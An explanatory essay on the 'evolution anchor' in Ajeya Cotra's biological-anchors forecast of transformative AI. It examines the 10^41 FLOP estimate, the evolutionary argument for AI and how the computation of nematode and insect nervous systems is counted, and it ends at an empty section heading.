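# The evolution anchor: estimating the total computation behind the evolution of human intelligence

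## What is the evolution anchor?

The evolution anchor is a hypothesis about how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. It equates that amount with all the computation that animal nervous systems have done, from the first neurons to modern humans. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, put the total at about 10^41 arithmetic operations in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. The report became one of the best-known attempts to forecast when TAI might arrive. It used six "biological anchors", each an estimate of the computation needed for training based on some quantity from biology. The evolution anchor was the largest of the six.

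The unit of computation here is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these steps that a machine or a brain performs per second. Quantities in this field vary so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Cotra estimates that the largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar, took about 10^23 FLOP. The evolutionary total is 18 orders of magnitude larger. A supercomputer running at 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of the fastest scientific machines, would need about three million billion years to perform that many operations.

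Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them little by little until the network does well at a task. Training is therefore a search through an enormous number of possible settings for one that works.

Natural selection is a search too, although nothing directs it. Offspring differ slightly from their parents because genes mutate and recombine. Some variants survive and reproduce better in their surroundings, so their genes make up more of the next generation, and the process repeats. Each animal is in effect one trial of one genome. Whatever its nervous system computes between birth and death is part of the computation used in that trial, and the evolutionary total is the sum over all trials. In its 2022 visual guide to Cotra's report, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies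 trends in AI, described evolution as "a really big search algorithm" that eventually stumbled across the human brain.

### Cotra's hypothesis

Cotra wanted to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, and from that, when somebody could afford to do it. Nobody had trained such a model, so she had nothing to measure directly. The human brain was the one working example of general intelligence, and either growing up or evolution might count as its training. For growing up, a brain running at about 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs about 10^24 FLOP. For evolution, Cotra multiplied roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by roughly 10^25 FLOP/s for all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment, and got 10^41 FLOP.

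Seventeen orders of magnitude separate those two answers. Cotra put four more anchors in the gap. These start from the brain's running speed and work out how much data a model of that power would need. Much depends there on the "horizon", the stretch of experience a model has to go through before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. Her six hypotheses, with the median training compute and the probability she gave to each, look like this:

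| Anchor | Basis | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's speed; feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed; as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain's speed; feedback within hours or days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
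| Neural network, long horizon | Brain's speed; feedback within months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The lifetime figure is well above 10^24 because Cotra scaled it up about a thousandfold to account for the inefficiency of current methods, then ruled out or gave less probability to levels of compute that companies could already afford.

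The weights add up to 90%, and Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that training would take more computation than any of the anchors implies. The evolution anchor's own 10% is therefore the chance that the smallest training run that works would take roughly as much computation as evolution did.

For that to be true, a transformative model must need some critical ability that natural selection worked on, such as learning a new skill from few examples. Human-designed methods must also save very little computation compared with simulating natural selection from a primitive starting point. Cotra imagined that starting point as a randomly connected network of a few dozen neurons. She was sceptical that the evolution anchor was the right one to use, and she had spent less time on it than on any of the others.

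### An estimate or an upper bound

People use the figure of 10^41 to support two different claims. The first is an estimate that training will take about 10^41 FLOP, because engineers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection. The second treats the figure as an upper bound. Training should take at most about that much, because engineers ought to do no worse than a blind process.

Cotra treats the evolution anchor as both an estimate and an upper bound. She states the hypothesis as an estimate, writing that we should expect our methods to be "about as efficient as natural selection". A few pages later she uses it as an upper bound, putting about 90% probability on that much computation or less being enough with 2020 methods. She could see how someone might give the bound a 25% chance of failing, but not how anyone would defend 50%.

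Her first reason for trusting the bound was that machine learning had already made substantial progress on things animals evolved to do, such as recognising objects, with vastly less compute than evolution used. Training AlphaStar took less compute than one second of evolutionary history. If engineers could get only as much capability from a given amount of compute as natural selection did, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. Instead, it could play StarCraft II, a complicated strategy game. This is decent evidence for the bound, but also evidence against the estimate.

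Her probability curve for the hypothesis has its median at the evolutionary total, with a spread of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail towards less computation. She believed there were fairly straightforward ways to improve on evolution, so she could have shifted the whole curve in that direction. She left it where it was, partly to keep the report simple and partly as "an easy fudge" for computation she hadn't counted, such as simulating the DNA of early animals that had hardly any neurons.

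The difference matters because the two claims fail for different reasons. If engineers' training methods prove a million times more efficient than natural selection, the estimate is far too high, but the bound still holds. If the count omits something a rerun of evolution would need, or if evolution on Earth depended on great luck, 10^41 FLOP might not be enough to reproduce the result, and the bound could be wrong.

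Readers have tended to conflate the two claims. Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, introduces the anchor as an upper bound and then summarises it with Cotra's sentence about methods as efficient as natural selection. He found the anchor persuasive because it was a bound, accepting that anyone who literally reran evolution, or used as much computation as it did, would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the post, remarked that it isn't clear whether Cotra's phrase refers to simulating all of evolution. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the framework as a whole sets bounds, though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard.

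The bound affects Cotra's forecast more than a 10% weight suggests. She assumed that if the requirement in 2020 was higher than the evolution anchor, nobody would develop transformative AI this century. Her confidence in the bound therefore capped the forecast probability at about 90%. The resulting probability for 2100 was about 78%, according to Epoch AI.

### Earlier forms of the idea

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued from the 1970s onwards that the evolution of intelligence in animals was a guide to building it in machines, but he based his forecasts on how much computation a brain performs as it runs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a sharp critic of Cotra's method, objected that this leaves out the training phase. According to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page that summarises the dispute, he thinks the proper anchor for training lies between evolution and a human childhood. Evolution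 eventually finds good things by blind chance, while a child is an intelligent learner who gets as much as possible out of experience. Yudkowsky expected new paradigms to make AI more efficient by moving the field from the evolutionary end towards the childhood end.

Eric Baum's book *What Is Thought?* (2004) treated the mind as the product of a vast evolutionary computation. Baum argued that some of the progress relevant to AI came early, in the organisation of the genome, so a count starting with neurons would miss part of the search. In 2008 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, thought engineers could retrace evolution's progress in far less time and with fewer resources, though he conceded that the computation evolution had used was far out of reach.

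Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), which asked how much computation it would take to rerun evolution. They also warned that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely that happens, so evolution's success on Earth may be weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra's contribution was to include the total in a quantitative forecast and assign it a probability.

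### Later verdicts

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast earlier, to a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She did so because she had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative", saw more potential in training on short horizons, and thought the field had moved surprisingly fast. The update doesn't directly concern evolution, but it shifts attention to the low-compute end of the table, where the short-horizon anchor is ten orders of magnitude below the evolutionary total.

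In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander thought the original forecast, centred on the 2050s, was about twenty years too late. He attributed most of the error to one growth rate. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make each FLOP about 30% more effective every year, but Epoch AI later estimated the gain at about 200%. Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by those gains, had been growing 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold implied by the older assumptions.

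Alexander thought the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancel out. The average lands near the medium-horizon anchor, and dropping the others barely changes the model's estimates. The figures in Cotra's table support this. Weighting the exponents by her probabilities gives an average of about 34.6, against 34.5 for the medium-horizon anchor alone, though this is a cruder method than Cotra's, which mixed whole probability curves. But the anchors cancel out only in the middle of the forecast. No low anchor offsets the evolution anchor at the far end, where the question is whether transformative AI could stay out of reach all century.

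Alexander also gives the evolution figure as 10^45, which is 10,000 times the 10^41 in Cotra's report, and he doesn't explain the difference. This looks like a mistake. Putting 10^45 into the table would raise the weighted average by less than half an order of magnitude, so his argument still holds, but the difference matters to anyone using the total as an upper bound.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the discussion forum LessWrong, rejects the idea that cancelling is a defence. It argues that over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor belongs to nematodes, a group of tiny worms, and that what happens inside individual nematodes is irrelevant to how humans evolved. If a method produces an answer like that, the reply argues, its more sensible-looking answers deserve suspicion too. This is a good objection to the estimate, since it's hard to see why the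 computation needed to train an AI should depend on the number of worms in the soil. It is a much weaker objection to the upper bound, because including irrelevant worms only makes the bound higher than it needed to be.

The faster growth that Alexander reports makes 10^41 look less remote. Starting from the roughly 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI used in 2020 to train its language model GPT-3, effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year would reach the evolutionary total in the early 2050s. At 10.7-fold a year, it would do so in the late 2030s. These dates are extrapolations rather than forecasts, because spending, chips and algorithms would all have to keep improving at their recent pace for another decade. Algorithms alone would have to contribute more than eight orders of magnitude, whereas Cotra allowed for about five on this anchor by 2100.

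## Does the evolution of human minds show that engineers can build one?

The date when anyone could afford 10^41 FLOP only matters if evolution's success is evidence about what engineers can do. The claim that it is such evidence is called the evolutionary argument for AI, and it predates the evolution anchor. Roughly, the argument is that a process with no foresight produced human intelligence, so engineers, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it too.

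### The comparison with flight

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared AI with heavier-than-air flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and people surpassed biological flight within a few decades of building one. Moravec thought intelligent animals should give AI researchers the same confidence. He also stressed that there was more than one example, since octopuses and squid evolved their large brains separately from vertebrates. He described a filmed octopus that spent a long time probing a corked fishbowl, retreated to its den several times, then pulled the cork to get at the lobster inside.

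A flying machine also needs enough power for its weight. Moravec wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", and he believed that AI researchers lacked the equivalent in computing power. He calculated that a standard research computer of the time was about a million times too slow to match human vision, and thought that electronics could close the gap in a decade. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), he stated the assumption behind the comparison with flight, that if nature has evolved something, designing its equal is "not an impossibly difficult task".

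The comparison with flight helps answer the worry that engineers must repeat evolution's search to match its results, since they built aeroplanes without doing so. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes how a sceptic might have argued against aeroplanes. Evolution took billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, so engineers might have to breed flying machines in the same way, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. But flight is a single success that Moravec picked after the fact, so it can't show that engineers usually match what nature has evolved, let alone how long they take.

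### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument a more formal structure:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. Things that might prevent human-level AI include disasters, a lack of interest and deliberate efforts to stop it. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, though he gave it better than even odds by 2100.

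The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Chalmers believes it because evolution worked without intelligence or forethought, so people who use their intelligence should be much faster. He also noted that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution had supernatural help, followed a history too complex for anyone to reproduce, or needed an enormous amount of luck. To deal with these objections, he suggested adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises.

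That addition makes the second premise easier to accept, but anyone who suspects that evolution was extraordinarily lucky will now reject the first. The new wording clarifies where the disagreement is without settling it. It also does little to address complexity, since even a mechanical history could be too long and intricate to repeat.

### Possible in principle and feasible soon

The evolutionary argument is sometimes used to support two conclusions of very different strength. One is that human-level intelligence is physically possible. Human brains exist, so unless they depend on something outside physics, matter can be arranged to do what they do. This holds however the brain came about, even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10^1000.

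The other conclusion is that engineers can find a working design with the time, money and computers they are likely to have. How the brain came about matters a great deal to this conclusion, because a design that took immense luck or computation to find might stay out of reach for a very long time. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion releases energy, but nobody could have used that fact to predict when a fusion power station would open.

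Moravec's comparison with flight is good evidence that human-level AI is possible, but his forecast of when it would be feasible failed. The 1978 version of his essay held out hope of machines equivalent to humans "perhaps by the next decade". Chalmers was more careful about feasibility. He acknowledged that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult and that the field had a long record of failed optimism. He also thought that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and that extrapolating from faster hardware was therefore a poor guide.

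### The argument from problem difficulty

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, divided the evolutionary argument in two, according to whether engineers would copy evolution's method. In what they call the argument from problem difficulty, engineers may use any method they like:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
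3. If it is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. Therefore, engineers will produce human-level AI before too long.

"Non-hard" here describes a world in which a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and in which most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. In a hard world, workable designs are rare and evolution needs extraordinary luck to find one. Our existence doesn't tell us which world we live in, because all observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet.

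Shulman and Bostrom were willing to grant the fourth premise, though it assumes that people will want to build such a system and be free to do so. Chalmers's exceptions for disasters and deliberate prevention are therefore useful here too.

The third premise is harder to justify. Something non-hard for evolution is non-hard for a process with hundreds of millions of years, enormous populations and a whole planet on which to test them. Engineers have much less of all three. They can think ahead, but the history of life can't show whether this makes up for the difference, because that depends on what engineers can do. Shulman and Bostrom therefore say that optimism about engineers needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. Without it, the argument assumes a large part of what it is supposed to prove.

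There is some evidence about what engineers can do. Moravec pointed out that people exchange ideas on a massive scale and can often predict how a simple experiment will turn out before trying it. He thought this was why civilisation was developing new capabilities orders of magnitude faster than biological evolution had. The small amount of compute AlphaStar needed is also evidence about engineers. But someone could be persuaded by both pieces of evidence without considering whether intelligence was easy to evolve.

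If engineers can solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind evolution, then it doesn't matter whether intelligence was one of those problems. Shulman and Bostrom note that the evolutionary argument would then be "otiose", or superfluous.

Suppose, for illustration, that you give engineers a 90% chance of success if intelligence is non-hard for evolution and a 10% chance if it is hard. If you then learn something that raises your confidence in "non-hard" from 50% to 90%, your overall estimate of the engineers' chances rises from 50% to 82%. If you had instead given them a 95% chance in the non-hard case and a 94% chance in the hard case, the same discovery would raise your estimate only from 94.5% to 94.9%.

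The argument also wouldn't persuade a thorough pessimist, who expects engineers to fail whether or not evolution needed extreme luck. It works best on people in between, who think engineers can probably find what evolution needed little luck to find, but would get stuck where it needed extreme luck.

### The argument from evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that imitates natural selection. It generates many variants of a design and scores each one with a fitness function, which is the rule that decides which variants survive. It then makes altered copies of the survivors and repeats the process. Shulman and Bostrom's other version of the argument is that such a program, on a fast enough computer, could do what evolution did. It starts from the same two premises as the argument from problem difficulty and continues differently:

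3. Before long, computers will be fast enough for evolutionary algorithms to repeat, on a human timescale, the optimisation that natural selection carried out in our evolutionary past.
4. Therefore, before long, we will be able to use these algorithms to produce some of the same results, including human-level intelligence.

If intelligence is non-hard for evolution, and the program matches the search that took place on Earth, then the search should succeed again, even if engineers are not good at inventing things. But the argument also requires an estimate of how much computation the search would take, to compare with the computers people are likely to have.

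Shulman and Bostrom estimated that repeating evolution's search in a year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, whereas the best supercomputer of the time reached 10^16. They assumed that computers become ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, in line with the long-running trend known as Moore's law. A century of such growth would add about 15 orders of magnitude, only just enough to reach the bottom of their range.

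The argument can still succeed if engineers find ways to search that need much less computation. Shulman and Bostrom expected a large reduction, since most of what natural selection does has nothing to do with intelligence. They couldn't say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they doubted it would be enough. The argument would also depend on human ingenuity again, because designing a feasible search might take a great deal of it, while a literal rerun of evolution would take very little.

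Without a good estimate of those savings, they suggested falling back on the argument from problem difficulty, which may be easier to support on intuitive grounds. Because this argument doesn't rely on a compute estimate, no such estimate can refute it, but it is also very imprecise. "Not extremely difficult" doesn't correspond to a particular number of FLOP or a particular decade, and two people could both accept it while one expected human-level AI in ten years and the other in two hundred.

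### Published objections

An early set of objections to Moravec, the unsigned *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), survives in the computer files of John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. The comments express doubt that the AI methods of the day would reach human level even with a billion times more processing power, and suggest that existing computers might reach it if programmed well enough. On this view, AI lacks the right ideas, and knowing that evolution produced human intelligence does little to help forecast when people will find them.

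The comments also point out that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". This remark, aimed at Moravec's use of animals as evidence for neural networks, is correct but doesn't weaken the evolutionary argument, which depends on the reverse claim that engineers can find whatever evolution can. If engineers also have options that evolution never had, that only helps them.

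Chalmers's article led to a symposium in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Awret (2012) writes in *Introduction* that the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky held that the evolutionary argument fails to show that AI will arrive soon. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers took the objection to be that evolution may have depended on more complexity than anyone could reproduce artificially in the time available. He answered that engineers don't have to reproduce the history of life, because they only need a process similar enough to produce an intelligent system, and it could take quite a different route. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument that such a process would be simple enough, but said he would be surprised if it weren't.

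Chalmers also accepted that luck was a serious worry, though he leaned towards thinking that intelligence was fairly easy to evolve. He gave the evolutionary argument "a secondary role", behind the argument that people will eventually be able to simulate a human brain in detail. That order seems right, because copying an existing brain doesn't involve searching for a design, so it doesn't matter how long evolution took or how much luck it involved.

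Thorstad's (2024) more recent critique of Chalmers and Bostrom, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, has little bearing on this argument. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI systems will improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues, for example, that good ideas become harder to find as research proceeds, and that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. But he grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and the evolutionary argument is meant to show only that human-level AI is feasible.

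Thorstad's discussion of hardware is more relevant. He notes that the chip industry kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by spending vastly more on research, as the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold. He adds that most forecasters think the trend will end this decade or has already ended. This weakens the case that faster chips will make a rerun of evolution affordable, but it does not affect the argument from problem difficulty.

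### Which form the evolution anchor relies on

The evolution anchor relies mainly on the argument from evolutionary algorithms, because only that version of the argument from evolution gives an amount of computation that can be compared with what future computers could perform. Shulman and Bostrom considered the size of that amount a weakness because it made rerunning evolution infeasible, but Cotra treated it as a requirement that growing budgets and better algorithms might one day meet.

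Cotra, however, was asking about the training methods of 2020 rather than evolutionary algorithms, so she also had to assume that those methods get at least as much out of each FLOP as natural selection did. Like the third premise of the argument from problem difficulty, this assumption is about engineers, and the support for it has to come from outside evolution. But it is more modest, because it doesn't require engineers to solve the problem quickly or cheaply.

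If the anchor is read as a literal rerun of evolution, it doesn't need that assumption, but the estimate must then include the computation for simulating everything else the rerun would need, such as bodies and their surroundings. Both readings require that intelligence not be hard for evolution to produce, because the total covers the search on only one planet.

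## How is the total computation of evolutionary history counted?

Nobody can measure what the nervous systems of extinct animals computed. People who estimate the evolutionary total therefore start from animals alive today, work out how much computation those animals do in a second, and assume that the past was similar. The formula is:

Total FLOP = animals alive at one time × FLOP/s per animal × seconds elapsed

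Lifespans don't appear in the calculation, because when one animal dies another takes its place. Suppose that 10^21 worms are alive at any moment and that each lives for two weeks, or about 1.2 million seconds. Over 10^16 seconds, about 10^31 worms live and die. If each runs at 10^4 FLOP/s, it performs about 10^10 FLOP in its lifetime, and all the worms together perform about 10^41. If they lived for only one week, twice as many worms would live and die over the same period, but each would perform half as much computation, so the total would be the same.

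A complete count would apply the formula to every kind of animal in every period and add up the results. In practice, people count only the group of animals they think does the most computing, because when quantities differ by factors of ten or more, the largest makes up nearly all of the sum. They could pick the wrong group, however. Cotra picked nematodes, while Shulman and Bostrom picked insects.

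### Why count brains rather than animals?

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons and asked how much computation it would take to simulate each one. Counting creatures would be simpler, but their number doesn't tell you how powerful a computer you would need to repeat evolution's search. In an evolutionary algorithm, the fitness function usually takes the most computation, and Shulman and Bostrom thought that testing a candidate for intelligence would plausibly mean simulating how its brain develops, learns and thinks. In *What Is Thought?*, Baum put the number of creatures that have ever existed very roughly at between 10^30 and 10^40, to show that evolution couldn't have searched the space of possible genomes by brute force. The bottom of that range is too low if bacteria count as creatures, since several times 10^30 of them are alive today.

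"FLOP/s per animal" means the speed a computer would need to do the same job as the animal's nervous system, since nervous systems don't perform floating-point operations. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) list this conversion among the anchor's assumptions, along with the assumption that the brain activity of every animal that ever had neurons is the right measure of what it took to produce human intelligence. They accept both for the sake of the exercise, though they describe the link between FLOP and intelligence as "abstract and weird".

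### Counting nematodes

Almost all animals have neurons, so Cotra assumed that the first nervous systems appeared around the time animals split from the other eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. According to TimeTree, an online database of when groups of organisms diverged, this split happened about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9×10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

For the number of animals, she used the nematodes. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive today, and she took the middle of the range, 10^21. She assumed that each performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, noting that *C. elegans*, a nematode that biologists have studied in great detail, has about 7,500 synapses, or connections between neurons. This works out at slightly more than one operation per synapse per second. The rest is multiplication:

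- 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s
- 10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra compared the nematodes' total computation with that of humans, the animals with the most powerful brains. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each total 7×10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes. The 10^15 figure matches the best guess in Joe Carlsmith's report on brain computation for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Carlsmith's guess applies to one particular type of brain model, and he warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on the question.

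Humans come close to nematodes in total FLOP/s only because so many people are alive today. Before agriculture there were fewer than ten million people, according to Shulman and Bostrom. Ten million human brains perform 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' total. Even if that many people had been alive throughout the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed, their brains would have performed only about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the evolutionary total.

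Cotra assumed that the population of very small animals stayed roughly constant, and concluded that the "average ancestor" had about as much computing power as a nematode. The word "ancestor" is confusing because today's nematodes are our distant cousins, and no single species in our line of descent is likely to have been as numerous as all nematode species combined. Her figure of 10^21 makes more sense as a rough count of all the animals alive at one time, which is also how she defines the anchor.

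Her text is also inconsistent about time. She dates the first neurons to 600 million years ago but later describes evolutionary history as lasting about a billion years, which would be 3.2×10^16 seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt repeat the mismatch when they summarise her inputs, equating 10^9 years with 10^16 seconds. Without the rounding, the total is 1.9×10^41 FLOP for 600 million years and 3.2×10^41 FLOP for a billion.

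A few pages later, Cotra puts our ancestors' computation at about 3×10^24 FLOP/s instead of 10^25. She doesn't explain the change, but dividing 10^41 FLOP by a billion years gives almost exactly that number, so she may have worked backwards from the total. These slips matter little because they change the answer by a factor of about three, whereas the range for the nematode population alone gives totals from 10^40 to 10^42.

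### Counting the neurons of insects

Shulman and Bostrom began with insects, because insects dominate the biomass of land animals, with ants alone making up some 15–20%. About 10^19 insects are alive at any one time. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, Shulman and Bostrom gave every insect the brain of a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24 neurons. They then multiplied by ten, as a round allowance for birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (tiny aquatic crustaceans), and got 10^25 neurons without counting those animals separately.

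The next step was to decide how many FLOP/s it takes to simulate one neuron. That depends on how much of the neuron's behaviour the simulation has to reproduce, and Shulman and Bostrom considered four levels of detail:

- Models that treat whole groups of neurons as units cost 100 to 1,000 times less than the simplest models of single neurons, or about 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.
- The simplest models of single neurons take about 1,000 FLOP/s.
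- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical currents that make a neuron fire, takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s.
- Multicompartmental models divide each neuron into many sections and simulate them separately. They take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much again, or up to about 1.2×10^10 FLOP/s.

Finally, they imagined replaying a billion years of evolution in a single year. They knew that this was longer than nervous systems have existed. The simulation would have to run a billion times faster than life did, so the computer's speed would need to be:

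10^25 neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9

Their estimate ranges from 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure follows from their inputs, since 10^25 × 1.2×10^10 × 10^9 is 1.2×10^44, but the lower one does not. The least demanding model they mention needs about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 10^25 × 1 × 10^9, or 10^34, a thousand times their lower figure. Getting 10^31 would require a model that uses only 0.001 FLOP/s per neuron, or one operation about every 17 minutes.

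They don't show their working, but a single mistake would explain the difference. Multiplying the number of neurons by the speed-up gives 10^34. If you then reduce this by three orders of magnitude for the models that need less computation, but forget to multiply by the baseline of 1,000 FLOP/s, you get 10^31.

Correcting the error strengthens their conclusion that a century of improvement in chips wouldn't be enough for a straightforward rerun of evolution. At the rate of progress they assumed, reaching 10^34 FLOP/s would take about 20 years longer than reaching 10^31.

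### Comparing the totals

Cotra estimates a total amount of computation, whereas Shulman and Bostrom estimate the speed needed to replay evolution over their chosen period of one year. A ten-year replay would need a tenth of the speed. Multiplying their figures by the number of seconds in a year, about 3.2×10^7, converts them to totals. Dividing Cotra's total by the same number gives the speed a one-year replay would need on her count.

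| Count | All brains at one time (FLOP/s) | One-year replay (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 10^25 | 3×10^33 | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as published | 10^22 | 10^31 | 3×10^38 |
| Low end recalculated, 1 FLOP/s per neuron | 10^25 | 10^34 | 3×10^41 |
| Simple neuron model, 1,000 FLOP/s | 10^28 | 10^37 | 3×10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, 1.2 million FLOP/s | 10^31 | 10^40 | 4×10^47 |
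| Most detailed model, 1.2×10^10 FLOP/s | 10^35 | 10^44 | 4×10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom's published range begins well below Cotra's total. The corrected range begins within a factor of three of her total, and that difference comes from their use of a full billion years. The match is largely a coincidence rather than independent confirmation, because Shulman and Bostrom count far more neurons than Cotra but assign very little computation to each one.

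*C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 10^21 worms like it have about 3×10^23 neurons. Shulman and Bostrom count about 33 times as many. But Cotra's 10,000 FLOP/s per worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, compared with 1 FLOP/s in the least demanding simulation, so the differences cancel out and the two totals are about the same.

The rest of the spread in the table, ten orders of magnitude from the recalculated low end to the top, comes entirely from the choice of neuron model, since the number of neurons is the same in all those rows. A useful way to choose between the models is to see what each implies for a human brain, which has a little under 10^11 neurons. The least demanding model would put a human brain at 10^11 FLOP/s, the simple neuron model at 10^14, Hodgkin–Huxley at about 10^17 and the most detailed model at about 10^21. Cotra's figure for the human brain is 10^15, between the simple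 neuron model and Hodgkin–Huxley. Someone who accepts that figure has little reason to use either end of Shulman and Bostrom's range.

The same person should probably expect a total above 10^41 if Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count is right. Cotra's figures imply about 33 FLOP/s per neuron for a nematode and about 10,000 for a human, mostly because human neurons have many more synapses. Insect neurons probably fall in between. Over a billion years, 10^25 neurons would perform about 10^43 FLOP at the nematode rate and about 3×10^45 FLOP at the human rate.

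That would make Cotra's total between 100 and 30,000 times too low. It would also make nematodes the wrong group to count, because insects and other larger animals did most of the computing. But Shulman and Bostrom deliberately chose a high number of neurons per insect. If a typical insect has 3,000 neurons instead of 100,000, all living insects together have about a tenth as many neurons as the nematodes, and counting nematodes looks reasonable again. The shortcut therefore depends on the average number of neurons in an insect, one of several inputs that nobody knows very well.

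The two counts also had different purposes. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish between the computation evolution took to develop human intelligence and the computation people would need to simulate something similar with modern technology, and they point out that critics of the anchor don't make this distinction explicit. Cotra wanted to estimate the first quantity, so she used one estimate of the useful work a nervous system does. Shulman and Bostrom wanted to estimate the second, and since nobody knows how faithful the simulation would have to be, they included models so detailed that most of the computation might be spent simulating the chemistry and electricity of cells. The upper rows of the table, whose models need less computation, are therefore closer to what the evolution anchor is supposed to measure. The bottom two rows are better read as the computation needed for a cautious simulation.

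### What the counts leave out

Each count leaves out the animals that contribute most to the other. Cotra says her figure for nematodes excludes other animals with similar or smaller nervous systems, and she doesn't count insects. Shulman and Bostrom don't mention nematodes, but adding the nematodes' 3×10^23 neurons would raise their total of 10^25 by only 3%.

Both counts also project modern populations into the distant past. This is less realistic for insects, which have existed for less than half of the billion years in Shulman and Bostrom's replay. The earliest part of that period predates nervous systems, so there were no neurons to count. Shortening the replay to the 600 million years that Cotra started from would remove 40% of the total, which is too little to matter in an order-of-magnitude estimate.

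Neither figure includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere rejected the idea that simulating every neuron would be enough, because neurons respond to stimuli that must also be computed. He was willing to accept Cotra's comparison of tiny brains with large ones, though he hadn't checked the literature. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that they left out bodies and surroundings. Estimates based on the energy that reaches the Earth avoid counting neurons, but they measure something much broader than brain activity.

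The largest omission is life without neurons. Cotra suggested that a fuller count might include the precursors of true neurons, which would push the starting date back. Going back to single-celled life would greatly increase the total. Between 4×10^30 and 6×10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus) are alive today, about five billion for every nematode. If simulating each one took just 1 FLOP/s, they would add about 5×10^30 FLOP/s, half a million times Cotra's figure for all nervous systems.

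Shulman and Bostrom argue for starting with nervous systems because engineers can skip much of what evolution had to solve first. Computers run on electricity, for example, so engineers don't need to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy. This is a good reason to leave bacteria out of an estimate of what engineers have to search for. But it doesn't apply to a rerun of evolution from the first cells, which would have to produce those molecules, and then neurons, before any of the computation in the table could begin.

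## How well are the population and brain figures known?

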